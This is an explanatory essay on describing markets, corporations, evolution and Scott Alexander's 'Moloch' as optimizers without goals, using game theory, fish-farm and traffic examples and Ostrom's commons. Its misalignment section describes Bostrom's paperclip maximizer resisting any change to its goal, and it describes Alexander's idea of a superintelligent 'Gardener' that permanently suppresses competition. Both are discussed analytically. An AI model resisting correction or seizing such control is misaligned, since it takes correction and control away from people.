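# Moloch, the market and the corporation as "slow AI": describing systems without a goal as rogue optimizers

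## What does it mean to describe a system without a goal as an agent?

To personify a system is to describe it as if it had wants, plans or a character. People often do this in ordinary speech, as when they say "the market wants lower rates", "the company decided" or "the race forces our hand". Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence do it to think about competition and business. The essayist Scott Alexander gave the name Moloch to whatever drives rivals to sacrifice things they all value, and the novelist Charles Stross called corporations "slow AI". Other writers liken capitalism to an imaginary machine that turns the world into paperclips.

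Taken literally, each of the everyday sentences needs somebody who wants, decides or forces. For "the company decided" there usually is somebody, or something close: a board voted and an officer signed the order. It is harder to find somebody for "the market wants lower rates", because people in the same market have opposing interests. People who already hold bonds gain when interest rates fall, because their bonds keep paying the old, higher rate, while people about to put their savings on deposit lose. A journalist who writes the sentence probably means that prices imply a cut is coming, or that many traders would profit from one, and neither is a wish held by the market. As for the race, the rivals make the choices, each considering what the others may do, and nobody else forces them.

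### Agents, optimizers and goal-holders

An agent is a system that chooses actions because of their effects, and would choose differently if those effects were different. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar definition and explains it by contrasting a firm with a rock. A firm sets its price to maximize profit, and would set a different price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe as well as a valve can, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

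The paper's worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the opposite one with probability 0.25. If it heads right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70; if it heads left, the probability is 0.30. If the probability that the cheese is on the right drops to 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has had a chance to learn of the change heads left. The paper treats this switch as the evidence of agency and builds a formal test on it.

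By Kenton and colleagues' definition, a thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would behave exactly as before if its heater were rewired to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat most AI systems trained by trial and error the same way, because the training process adapts but the finished system, once frozen, generally does not. Anyone asking whether a company or a market is an agent must therefore first decide what counts as part of the system.

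The standard for calling something an optimizer is lower than for calling it an agent. An optimizer is a process that reliably pushes the world towards states that rank high on some measure, whether or not anyone wants those states. On a generous reading, even a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley qualifies, with lowness as the measure. *Defining optimization*, an undated research note, acknowledges that there is no accepted formal definition and that people tend to feel they know an optimizing system when they see one. Calling a system an optimizer is therefore not very informative unless the writer names the measure and shows that the system keeps moving towards states that rank high on it after a disturbance.

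A goal-holder is a person, organization or machine that represents the result it aims at, whether in a memory, a set of minutes or a line of code, and acts on that representation. The rolling ball has no such representation.

### Evolution: optimizing without a goal

Biologists have had to deal with this sort of language since Darwin, whose critics complained that "selection" implies conscious choice. In the 1861 edition of *On the Origin of Species* (available on Darwin Online), Darwin granted that natural selection was literally a misnomer. He replied that chemists speak of the elective affinities of the elements, and nobody supposes that an acid chooses its base. He found it difficult "to avoid personifying the word Nature", by which he meant only the combined action of many natural laws.

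The peppered moth shows most clearly what the metaphor stands for. It has a pale form and a dark one, and it spends the day resting on bark. Soot from the Industrial Revolution blackened the trees, and dark moths became common. *Avian vision models and field experiments determine the survival value* recounts that lichen grew back and the pale form recovered after the Clean Air Acts of the 1950s.

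Sceptics doubted that birds were responsible, so the biologist Michael Majerus spent six years releasing 4,864 moths in a garden near Cambridge, twelve a night, on branches where the species normally rests. He counted a moth as eaten if it was gone four hours after sunrise, and through binoculars he saw birds take about a quarter of those that disappeared. Majerus died before he could publish, so Cook, Grant and colleagues analysed his results in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth* (2012). A dark moth's chance of surviving the day was about 91 per cent of a pale one's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 84 to 97. Among wild moths trapped nearby, the dark share fell from 12 per cent in 2001 to 1 per cent in 2007, and the difference in survival was large enough to account for the fall.

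Nothing in this process represents a well-camouflaged moth. A robin eats the moths it sees, yet the population moved towards better camouflage, both when the dark form spread and when it declined. *Estimation of Selection Intensity Against Dark Color Forms of the Spittlebug* cites estimates for the strength of selection on the moth, on a scale where 0.1 means a disadvantage of roughly a tenth. Selection was 0.332 in favour of the dark form during its rise and, on average over 26 British sites, 0.113 against it during its decline. The measure was success in leaving offspring throughout, but the colour that did best on it changed with the bark.

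Selection on the moth's colour is therefore an optimizer without a goal-holder. Whether it is also an agent is less clear, because the process did respond when the world changed. It doesn't meet the definition above, since dark moths became rare because birds had already eaten them, and nobody chose paleness for its effects. But Kenton and colleagues let their mouse learn about the cheese through repeated trials, and one could argue that generations of moths are repeated trials too.

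The philosopher Samir Okasha gives a more practical reason for caution in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). He distinguishes treating evolution's products as agents from treating the process itself as one. Treating a cactus as if it grew spines in order to survive helps a biologist explain the cactus. Treating selection itself as an agent more often causes confusion, and Okasha finds no theoretical guarantee that selection maximizes fitness in general. Selection worked in the case of the moths, but researchers had to take measurements to establish that.

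Okasha also requires "unity of purpose", meaning that an organism is agent-like when its traits evolved to serve a single overall end. In a review of the book, Robert A. Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees and that human beings, too, are often divided against themselves. The objection seems right, and it matters for companies because a firm may still have a policy when its sales and legal departments work against each other.

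Writers on AI have used evolution as a warning. *Evolution As Alien God*, an introductory page on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, describes evolution as an immensely powerful, slow and stupid god, but stresses that it works without a mind. This personification serves to replace a friendlier one, in which evolution is a wise designer.

### Misalignment and the paperclip maximizer

Misalignment is a gap between what a system brings about or pursues and what the people it should serve want. The definition includes both "brings about" and "pursues" because the term is used in both senses. In the summary of its chapter on loss of control, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes misaligned AI systems as having *goals* that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. Later, it also counts systems as misaligned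 if they only have a propensity to *behave* in conflict with those intentions. Only the wider definition could cover a market, and a writer who applies it to a market and then switches to the narrower one has assumed, without argument, that the market has a goal.

The *Report* describes two ways in which a model can go wrong. First, developers may give it a poor stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, AI systems that learned from people's reactions to their answers became more persuasive, but their answers were no more accurate than before. Second, the model may learn the wrong thing from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot instead of the coin.

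The paperclip maximizer is the extreme case of a wrong target. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) imagines a superintelligence, a machine far better than the best human minds in practically every field, whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Its programmers meant well but made a mistake in designing its goals. The machine has no ill will toward people, but it harms them as a side effect of turning the earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories to make the most paperclips. It resists any attempt to change its goal because a machine with another goal would make fewer of them.

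The paperclip maximizer became the standard picture of a misaligned AI largely, it seems, because it involves no malice or rebellion, only a narrow goal and great ability. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent machine would not necessarily see paperclips as pointless. The paper adds the instrumental convergence thesis, that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, such as resources and survival, because these are useful for almost anything. If both theses hold, paperclips can stand in for any goal that leaves out what people care about. Both theses are about agents, however. The maximizer represents its goal, plans for it and defends it, and anyone who compares capitalism to it has to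 show which of those features capitalism shares. Bostrom did not make the comparison in 2003; he held that corporations are not integrated enough to count as "intellects".

### How a bad result can come about without anyone choosing it

The prisoner's dilemma shows how people who all have goals can produce a result that is nobody's goal. Suppose two AI developers, A and B, can each either test a new model fully or rush it out. The payoffs below are illustrative. A's payoff comes first in each pair, and higher is better.

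| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A rushes** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B tests, A gets 5 by rushing and 3 by testing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing and 0 by testing. A does better by rushing in either case, and so does B, so both rush and get 1 each. If both had tested, they would have gotten 3 each. This is a coordination failure, in which the parties reach a result that all of them rank below another they could have reached together. A multipolar trap is the same kind of failure in a wider competition, where each party gains by sacrificing something all of them value.

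"The race forces our hand" is a fair summary of A's position in one respect, since A cannot reach 3, 3 alone, but "forces" is too strong. A can still test and accept a lower payoff, and a third party can change the payoffs. If a regulator deducts 3 points from every developer that rushes, rushing brings 2 against a rival that tests and −2 against one that rushes, so testing becomes the better choice in both cases. The explanation should therefore include the payoffs and whoever could change them.

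### A dynamic, a mechanism and an organization

Writers who compare social systems to rogue AI often group very different things together. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, Scott Alexander (2018) says that evolution optimizes for reproductive fitness, capitalism for money and politics for electability, and he counts modern corporations among these "non-human optimizers". He gives the example of Facebook, which has no incentive to act on its staff's knowledge that people enjoy meaningful offline relationships. He warns against taking the comparison too far. But Facebook differs from capitalism in having a chief executive who could order a change.

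Moloch is a pattern of incentives like the one in the table. It has no members or buildings. It exists wherever payoffs take that shape, whether among fishing fleets or software firms, and disappears when the payoffs change.

A market is a mechanism with rules about who may trade what and how a deal becomes binding, and with prices that move as people buy and sell. Traders have their own aims, and so did the people who wrote the rules, but the resulting price need not be one that any of them wanted.

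Of the three, the corporation is by far the best candidate for something that has a goal. It has officers, a budget and procedures for making and recording decisions. It can adopt a target, later learn that the target was a mistake and drop it. But its decisions can differ from what some of its directors want, as when the board votes five to four.

Some of these systems also contain others. Firms trade in markets, and some markets contain multipolar traps, so a single event, such as a wage cut across an industry, may involve all three.

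### Two ways to get the intention wrong

One error is to see an intention where there is none. A person who believes the market is punishing a government will look for a motive, when the explanation may be that thousands of bondholders, each worried about not being repaid, sold in the same week. Similarly, someone might mistake harm caused by the interaction of many AI systems for the plan of one of them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists misuse, misalignment and structural risks among the common categories of AI risk. This division helps avoid the error, because structural harm can arise from how several parties interact even if none of them intended it.

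The opposite error is to overlook an intention that somebody does have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that an AI system could undermine human control because a person designed or instructed it to do so. Classifying such a case as misalignment overlooks that person's intention. Blaming market forces for a plant closure likewise overlooks the board that voted for it.

An executive who says that the race forces the company's hand makes both errors at once, attributing to the race a will it does not have and leaving out the executive's own decision to rush.

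## What is Moloch, and does competition really destroy what everyone values?

In the Hebrew Bible, Moloch is a god to whom parents sacrifice their children by fire. Leviticus prescribes death for anyone who does so, and in the Second Book of Kings, King Josiah desecrates the site outside Jerusalem where the sacrifices took place. Some scholars think the word originally meant a kind of sacrifice, not a god. By the nineteenth century, writers were using the name for any idol or cause that demands too great a sacrifice.

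Allen Ginsberg applied the name Moloch to industrial civilization in part II of his poem "Howl", which he wrote in 1955. His Moloch has a body made of city and state, with money for blood, armies for fingers and windows for eyes. Ginsberg credited Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* as an influence. In the film, a factory machine turns into a Moloch that swallows its workers.

In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) reads Ginsberg's poem as an answer to the question of who keeps things the way they are if everyone hates them. He retells a joke from the *Principia Discordia*, the holy book of a parody religion, in which a man complains to the Goddess that people everywhere are hurting each other. She asks what is wrong with that if it is what they want. When he says that everybody hates it, she replies, "Oh. Well, then stop." People can't simply stop, because anyone who stops alone ends up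 worse off and changes very little. Commentators often take Ginsberg's Moloch to be capitalism, and Alexander agrees that capitalism is a big part of it, but he also applies the name to arms races, college degrees and scientific publishing. Researchers have since used the name in work on AI, including an experiment by Batu El and James Zou discussed in the Language Log post *"Moloch's bargain"?* (2025).

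Alexander does not believe in the demon, but he describes the system as an agent to show how little it resembles one. A reader who looks for someone who wants the prisons and smokestacks finds only people reacting to one another. Alexander is not consistent about this, however. Later in the essay he calls competition and optimization "blind idiotic processes" and says in the same sentence that they "fully intend" to deny humanity even one galaxy. These descriptions contradict each other, because a blind process has no intentions.

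His purest example is an imaginary country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks a rule, speaks against one or fails to enforce one. No tyrant imposes these rules. Everyone, including the leaders, hates them but obeys as long as they expect the others to obey.

### A thousand fish farms on one lake

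In Alexander's most detailed example, a thousand companies each run an identical fish farm on the same lake. In clean water, each farm earns $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste lowers the earnings of every farm, including its own, by $1 a month, so when all thousand pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter that costs $300 a month to run stops a farm's waste, so if every owner runs one, each farm earns $700 a month.

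Then one owner, Steve, disconnects his filter. He saves $300, loses $1 to his own waste and ends up with $999, while everyone else drops to $699. The others see this and disconnect theirs. If *k* farms have no filter running, a farm without one earns 1,000 − *k* dollars and a farm with one earns 700 − *k*:

| Farms without a filter | A farm with a filter earns | A farm without a filter earns |
|---|---|---|
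| 0 | $700 | – |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 300 | $400 | $700 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 |
| 700 | $0 | $300 |
| 999 | −$299 | $1 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 |

An owner who disconnects his filter gains $299 whatever the others do. He also costs the other 999 owners $1 each, so each disconnection leaves the owners $700 worse off in total. Once more than 300 have disconnected, even the polluters earn less than they did when everyone filtered. Steve would now like everyone to filter again, but he would lose $299 by going first. This is the prisoner's dilemma with a thousand players. Its potential function is $299 times the number of disconnected filters, which rises by exactly what each owner gains from his own move.

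All the owners except one, Mike, then sign a pact to use filters. Mike earns $999 while the signatories earn $699, and the pact fails. Alexander concludes that a self-interested owner has some reason to sign, but often a stronger reason to stay out while the others sign.

That depends on the terms of the pact. If it took effect only once all thousand owners had signed, and lapsed when anyone broke it, Mike would be choosing between $700 and $0, and he would sign. A fine of more than $299 a month for running without a filter would also be enough, and Alexander says that a government could easily solve the problem. The story also starts with all the owners voluntarily installing filters on a fully polluted lake. By the story's own logic, each would do better by leaving that to the others, so they must have coordinated once already.

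### From the lake to a general rule

Alexander draws a rule from cases like this one. Competitors are trying to get more of some X, such as profit, votes or offspring, and an opportunity comes up to get more of it by giving up something else they value. Whoever takes it pulls ahead, and the rest either do the same or fall so far behind that they disappear. Once all the remaining competitors have made the sacrifice, they are in roughly the same position relative to each other as before, but without the thing they gave up. Alexander expects this to repeat until people have traded away everything they can.

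Copying and elimination need different conditions, although the rule joins them with an "or". Owners on the lake copy Steve because they want to earn what he earns. They don't have to, since a farm with a filter still makes $699 after he disconnects his, and it loses money only once 700 others have followed him. If enough owners put up with Steve and kept their filters, the lake would stay nearly clean.

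Elimination is harsher. Alexander's example is a colony of rats on an island with plenty of food. At first the rats have time to make art. Their numbers grow until the island can feed no more of them, and then a sect that gives up art to look for food loses slightly fewer members in each generation than the others do. Eventually no rat makes art. This can happen without any rat deciding that art is not worth the trouble, and a rat that saw it happening could not stop it by continuing to make art.

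The weakest part of the rule is the claim that competitors eventually give up every other value. This would require that giving up a value always brings more X, but often it brings less. For example, a restaurant that stops washing its plates saves water but loses customers.

### Which of the examples are traps?

In the December 2019 blog post *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi Mowshowitz sums up the essay's fourteen examples as cases in which people can get caught in bad equilibria, where nobody can improve their own situation by changing course alone. That is accurate, but it also describes situations that aren't multipolar traps, because in a multipolar trap people must also sacrifice a value they share.

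The prisoner's dilemma and the fish farms fit the narrower description. So do arms races, in which each country spends on weapons because its neighbours do and none ends up safer. In what Alexander calls the two-income trap, families take on second jobs to outbid each other for houses near good schools, and then live in the same houses with less time at home. Governments can get into the same position when they cut taxes and regulations to lure businesses from one another. A clothing manufacturer who would lose his customers to cheaper rivals if he raised wages also fits, if he really would like to pay his workers more.

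Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a passage-by-passage reply to the essay, raises this doubt. Sweatshop owners may not care much about their workers, in which case low pay reflects what the owners want and an agreement among them would not raise it. Only evidence about the owners could settle this, such as whether they support or oppose a minimum wage that would bind them all.

Several other examples fit the pattern less closely. In a dollar auction, bidders compete for a banknote under rules that make the runner-up pay too, so each keeps raising the bid to avoid paying for nothing. People can lose a lot this way, but they can also decline to play, and Nintil points out that one person explaining the rules to the room would be enough to prevent this. The rats, the spread of farming and the growth of cancers are cases of selection. On Alexander's account, farming peoples displaced hunter-gatherers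 even if the hunter-gatherers lived better, so some groups replaced others rather than everyone accepting a worse life. In cancer, any values sacrificed are the patient's, because the cells have none.

Alexander sets the last four examples apart because something such as social stigma limits the competition in them, so the result is waste instead of a race to the bottom. The examples from education and science are both real coordination problems. Employers go by where applicants studied, so students pay for prestigious degrees whether or not they learn much. A scientist who adopts stricter statistics on her own will have fewer striking results to publish.

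The remaining two, subsidies to companies and the unpopularity of the US Congress, mostly are not. Alexander says he knows of nobody who supports corporate welfare on principle, yet he estimates that the US government spends around $100 billion a year on it. Nintil answers that the companies that get the money want it, and so do the people who work for them. They gain at other people's expense, and blaming Moloch leaves out those who lobbied for the subsidies.

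### What holds the process back, and what technology might do

If the rule worked without limit, people would already be living like the rats. Alexander gives four reasons why they are not.

The first is spare resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the animals that find it can feed without competing until their numbers catch up with the supply. Alexander thinks humanity is living through such a period, which the economist Robin Hanson calls the "dream time".

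Physical limits are the second reason. A slave owner who tried to save money by withholding food and sleep from his slaves would get less work out of them, so even an owner with no scruples has to allow some of both. A religious sect that wants as many children as possible still has to wait nine months for each one.

Third, competitors often have to please somebody to win. An Ethiopian coffee plantation cannot let its quality fall too far, or Americans will stop buying, and it cannot treat its workers too badly, or they will leave. Alexander considers this one of civilization's greatest achievements, but also fragile. If the plantation finds a pesticide that raises yields and makes customers ill without their knowing why, it can keep them satisfied while poisoning them. If a baby boom brings five applicants for every job, the plantation no longer has to treat workers well. People who are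 neither customers nor workers, such as a birdwatcher who cares about a rare species on the land, never had this protection.

The fourth reason is coordination, which for Alexander means agreements with some way of enforcing them. Governments provide this, as do schools that punish cheating and students who shun cheats. He adds that the people who run such institutions also compete for jobs and votes, so a government that keeps companies out of a trap can fall into one itself.

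Alexander expects technology to weaken all four. Drugs and tracking devices would let a slave owner push slaves past the old physical limits, and robots would need neither food nor sleep. Software copies of human minds, if anyone could make them, could multiply in minutes and soon use up any surplus. Once machines do every job better and more cheaply than people, companies no longer need people as workers, and people without wages are of little use as customers. He grants that the internet helps people organize, but coordination works only if those who want it hold most of the power, and a superintelligence would by definition hold more than everyone else together. He also worries about untraceable ways of selling, which no authority could shut down after a disaster.

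The argument is most convincing about labour. Companies' need for workers has protected those workers even from employers who care nothing for them, and a machine that replaces them would end that protection. The argument is less convincing about technology in general. On the lake, a cheap sensor that showed which farms were polluting would make a fine easy to enforce. A filter that cost less than $1 a month would end the problem, because each owner would save money by stopping his own waste. Alexander describes many inventions that create opportunities for sacrifice and few that remove them, and he gives no way of estimating which kind will matter more.

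A larger surplus has not always led to a larger population, either. As Nintil points out, women in rich countries now have fewer than two children on average, the opposite of what the rats would do. Alexander would presumably answer that software minds can multiply without wanting children, since someone only has to copy them, but that answer makes the forecast depend on a technology that does not exist.

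### Alexander's Gardener and Nick Land's Gnon

Alexander sees two likely endings if nothing changes. In one, somebody builds a superintelligence like Bostrom's paperclip maximizer. In the other, which he takes from Hanson, competing software minds edit themselves until they have cut everything that does not help them win, perhaps including consciousness. He calls the paperclip ending "the ultimate trap", but a paperclip maximizer with no rivals is not competing. It destroys what people value because it has a goal, whereas competition could lead Hanson's software minds to destroy the same things without any of them wanting to.

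Alexander's remedy is a single authority outside the competition, which he calls a Gardener because he considers a garden the opposite of a trap. He first considers an absolute monarch, who in theory has beaten all his rivals and can do what is best for everyone. He admits that the country then depends on one man's whims and may get a Stalin. Real monarchs also depend on generals and officials who could replace them, and Nintil adds that they compete with other monarchs.

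Alexander thinks a smaller walled garden would not be safe either. The writer Warg Franklin proposes using strong traditions and a strong ruler to shelter one society from the market and from military and cultural competition. Alexander replies that foreign armies, goods and diseases would still get in, so the society would have to compete, lose or spend more and more to keep them out.

He therefore thinks that only a Gardener for the whole universe would be enough, and that AI makes one achievable. A machine that can design a smarter machine, which can in turn design a smarter one, might get so far ahead that it could permanently suppress all competition. If it shared human values, people could live by them without being outcompeted.

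The remedy replaces a process without a goal with an agent that has one. If the Gardener's goal were slightly wrong, no rival would remain to limit the damage, which is the danger the paperclip maximizer was meant to illustrate. Alexander accepts this risk because he thinks the alternative is certain defeat. He says less about how to end up with a single benign Gardener when several developers may be racing to build it, and he grants that humanity would be in even worse trouble if several machines took off at once.

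The philosopher Nick Land supports the same process, which he calls Gnon, an altered and reversed abbreviation of "Nature and Nature's God". In Alexander's summary, Land holds that societies decline when they defy natural law, for example by supporting people who could not survive on their own, and that humans should conform to Gnon instead of resisting it. Alexander says that Land understood nearly everything but missed the orthogonality thesis, the claim that great intelligence can serve any goal. If that claim is true, whatever wins the competition may be brilliant and still not value art, love or people.

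Land rejects that thesis. He has argued on his blog that a mind that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent will outcompete a mind that serves any other goal, so intelligence has a direction of its own. Even if he is right about which mind would win, it does not follow that it should win. Someone who values people's lives has no reason to give them up just because a stronger system would do without them.

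### Does a little unselfishness change the result?

Nintil thinks that Alexander's pessimism comes from treating people as entirely selfish, and suggests that treating them as 95 per cent selfish would be nearly enough to change the conclusion. The country of electric shocks illustrates this. One evening somebody tells their family over dinner that the system is nonsense. The rules require the others to kill the speaker, but relatives don't do that, so they all agree to stop the shocks. They talk to friends one at a time, and eventually the system collapses.

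The lake is a harder case. Suppose that each owner counts a dollar lost by another owner as five cents of his own. He still gains $299 by disconnecting his filter, and the $999 of damage to the others counts as a loss of only about $50 to him, so he disconnects. He would have to count their dollars at 30 cents or more to keep the filter on. Or suppose that 5 per cent of the owners always filter. The other 950 farms pollute, and the owners who filter lose $250 a month each until they go bankrupt.

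The shocks continue only because people expect to be punished for disobeying, so a few who refuse to punish can bring the system down. But on the lake, an owner gains $299 by polluting, whatever anyone expects. A little goodwill will not outweigh that gain, though it might be enough for a few owners to patrol the lake and report polluters.

Nintil also argues that one-off dilemmas are rare, because people usually deal with each other repeatedly. Repetition does help on the lake. Suppose every owner filters until somebody stops, and then they all disconnect their filters for good. Steve would gain $299 in the first month and lose $700 in every later one, so cheating would pay only if a dollar next month were worth less than about 30 cents to him today. But carrying out this threat would require a thousand owners to ruin themselves over $1 a month of damage each, and one broken filter could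 trigger it.

The reply is more convincing about actual businesses. Companies can see where a contest is heading and leave it. In early 2000, PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com were competing so hard that PayPal's staff worked hundred-hour weeks, and then the two firms merged. Nintil takes such cases as evidence that capitalism differs from evolution. Evolution cannot foresee anything, whereas people would notice a threat such as an approaching meteorite and act.

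Nintil also cites research that finds no race to the bottom in pollution controls, but some evidence of one in certain countries' labour rules. All this counts against the idea that competitors have no choice. But their choices may still harm others, since a merger or a cartel may help sellers at their customers' expense.

### How perfect does competition have to be?

Mowshowitz objects to a different assumption, which he argues is common among people who despair over Moloch. They tend to think competitors must make any sacrifice that would strengthen them, because someone else will if they don't. That would be true only if competition were nearly perfect, but kingdoms do not reliably expand until they break, and coffee is not generally poisonous. His next post, *Perfect Competition*, sums up the argument by saying that perfect competition destroys everything except the quality people compete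 on, and since plenty of other things still exist, competition is imperfect.

The first of those premises goes too far. In economics, perfect competition means that many sellers offer the same product and none of them can affect its price. It drives prices down to costs, which removes the sellers' extra profit and benefits buyers. It does not drive wages down to subsistence unless labour is also extremely plentiful. That happens only if the population grows whenever there is more than enough to live on, as it does on the island of rats, or if machines do the work more cheaply. Fierce competition between firms is therefore not enough to produce the bleakest outcomes Alexander predicts.

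Much of this is compatible with Alexander's essay, since each of his four restraints explains why competition is imperfect now. He and Mowshowitz disagree about whether the restraints will last. Art and good coffee have survived so far, which does not settle that question but does show that traps need particular conditions. Anyone who forecasts a trap should therefore name those conditions and explain why they will hold.

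### People who governed their own commons

The best evidence that people can escape a trap without a monarch or a Gardener comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she studied pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems that their users ran themselves, some for centuries. Each user can gain by taking more than a fair share, much as Steve gains by polluting.

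Villagers in Törbel, in the Swiss Alps, had a rule dating from 1517 that nobody could send more cows to the shared summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. They could check it easily, because the number of cows a family sent up also determined its share of the cheese.

At Alanya, on the Turkish coast, about a hundred fishers had been quarrelling, sometimes violently, over the best places to fish. Over roughly a decade of trial and error, they worked out a system. They listed the fishing spots, drew lots for them every September and then moved along by one spot each day, so that everyone had a turn at the good ones. Enforcing this took very little effort, because a fisher whose turn it was at a good spot would be there to see anyone who had taken it.

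Ostrom found that the arrangements that lasted shared several features. It was clear who could use the resource. Users had a say in the rules, monitors answered to the users, and the government did not interfere with the users' right to organize. Penalties started small and rose for repeat offenders.

Alexander's story gives the fish farmers none of this, only a pact with no penalties. Monthly inspections and a fine that rose with each offence would deal with Steve without anyone having to threaten the whole lake.

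Ostrom's cases show that such solutions are possible, but not how common they are, since she chose her cases to find out what separates success from failure. She also described other Turkish fisheries, at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, whose users had failed to agree on workable rules. Her self-governing groups ranged from about 50 to 15,000 people, so a lake with a thousand owners is well within the range. Companies in a worldwide market are in a worse position than the fishers of Alanya, who knew everyone entitled to fish there and could see from their boats who was cheating.

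## Can a market or a race maximize something that nobody wants?

The idea behind Alexander's Moloch has earlier, more optimistic versions. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith describes a merchant who invests at home because he feels safer there, and who looks for the most valuable use of his money because he wants the profit. Without meaning to, he raises the income of the whole country, as if an "invisible hand" had led him to promote "an end which was no part of his intention". The hand stands for no actual agent, and the argument works just as well without it. Smith says that this happens frequently, not always.

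The economist Friedrich Hayek explained in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) how prices can coordinate strangers who have no common plan. If a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises and manufacturers all over the world use less of it, although hardly any of them know why the price rose. A planner who wanted the same result would have to collect facts scattered among thousands of people. Hayek compared the price system to a machine for registering change. A manufacturer can learn from the price what others will pay for tin, but not whether those who pay most need it most.

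In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen borrows Nick Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" for markets and technology together, which he expects to produce endless growth and abundance. Land wants people to conform to this process, whereas Andreessen insists that it works for people. Deciding between them requires knowing what the machine maximizes, if anything. Game theory can answer that question exactly for some simple systems.

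### What the fish farmers jointly maximize

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley developed the theory in "Potential Games" (1996). A game has a potential function φ if, whenever one player changes strategy while the others stay put, φ changes by exactly as much as that player's own payoff. In symbols, for every player *i*,

uᵢ(new strategy, others) − uᵢ(old strategy, others) = φ(new strategy, others) − φ(old strategy, others).

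Here uᵢ is the payoff of player *i*. Each player has a different payoff, but the same φ works for all of them. *Network Traffic, Congestion, and Potential Games* (Wolitzky, 2022) uses the prisoner's dilemma as an example, and the race between two AI developers from the first section works the same way. A developer gains 2 points by rushing if its rival tests and 1 point if its rival rushes. The potential is therefore 0 when both test, 2 when one rushes and 3 when both do. As the potential rises, the developers' combined payoff falls from 6 to 5 and then to 2.

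If players move one at a time, and only when the move benefits them, the potential rises with every move. In a game with finitely many outcomes it can't rise forever, so the players eventually stop at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody gains by moving alone. An observer could easily think they had been working towards it.

Most games have no potential, as Wolitzky notes. Suppose a fashion house wants its coats to look different from a cheap imitator's, while the imitator wants them to look the same. The house starts with red coats and the imitator with blue ones. The imitator switches to red, the house to blue, the imitator to blue and the house back to red. Each firm gained from every move it made, yet both are back where they started. A potential would have to rise with each of the four moves and still end at its original value, which is impossible.

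The lake with a thousand fish farms does have a potential: 299*u*, where *u* is the number of farms without a filter and $299 is what an owner gains by disconnecting his. Adding up the earnings of the farms without a filter and those with one gives a total monthly profit of

*u*(1,000 − *u*) + (1,000 − *u*)(700 − *u*) = 700,000 − 700*u*.

| Farms without a filter | Potential | Total monthly profit |
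|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $700,000 |
| 250 | $74,750 | $525,000 |
| 500 | $149,500 | $350,000 |
| 1,000 | $299,000 | $0 |

The owners' moves raise the middle column to its maximum while the right-hand column falls to zero. The columns move in opposite directions because the potential includes the $299 an owner gains from his own move but not the $999 the move costs his neighbours.

Nobody on the lake wants the potential to be high. An owner benefits when he raises it by disconnecting his own filter, but he loses $1 whenever another owner does the same. The lake still meets the definition of an optimizer, because if inspectors reconnected 400 filters overnight, the owners would soon disconnect them again. But it has no goal-holder, since no owner needs to calculate the potential, 299*u*, or even to have heard of it.

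### A new road that slows everyone down

Traffic is a less obvious case, because all the drivers want the same thing, a quick journey. In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can make everybody's journey take longer.

In the usual version, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End. One route goes through A and the other through B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The roads from A to End and from Start to B are wide and always take 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly, so every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

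Then the authorities open a link from A to B that takes practically no time. The first drivers to take both narrow roads need about 40 minutes, so others follow. Once all 4,000 have switched, each narrow road takes 40 minutes and the journey takes 80. Nobody can do better alone, because swapping a narrow road for a wide one would make the journey 85 minutes.

Let *x* be the number of drivers on the road from Start to A, and *y* the number on the road from B to End. The drivers jointly minimize

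Φ = (1 + 2 + … + *x*)/100 + (1 + 2 + … + *y*)/100 + 45(4,000 − *x*) + 45(4,000 − *y*).

Wolitzky explains a sum of this kind as the total delay if drivers entered each road one after another and were slowed only by those already on it. A driver who joins *x* others on the road from Start to A adds (*x* + 1)/100 minutes to Φ, which is exactly his own travel time on that road. He also delays each of the others by a hundredth of a minute, which Φ does not include.

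Before the link opens, each driver uses one narrow road, so *x* + *y* = 4,000, and Φ reaches its minimum of 220,020 when 2,000 drivers take each route. The link lets every driver use both narrow roads, and Φ falls to 160,040 when they all do. But the drivers' total travel time rises from 260,000 minutes to 320,000. Φ is a cost, so the potential in the earlier sense is −Φ.

The new link would shorten the average trip slightly if fewer drivers used it. The best plan would send 500 drivers over it and 1,750 along each of the old routes, for an average of slightly under 65 minutes. Wolitzky shows that a toll can bring about this plan if each driver pays for the delay he causes others, which economists call an externality. In this network, the right toll on each narrow road is worth 22.5 minutes of a driver's time. Counting the tolls, all three routes then take the equivalent of 90 minutes, so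 nobody has a reason to switch.

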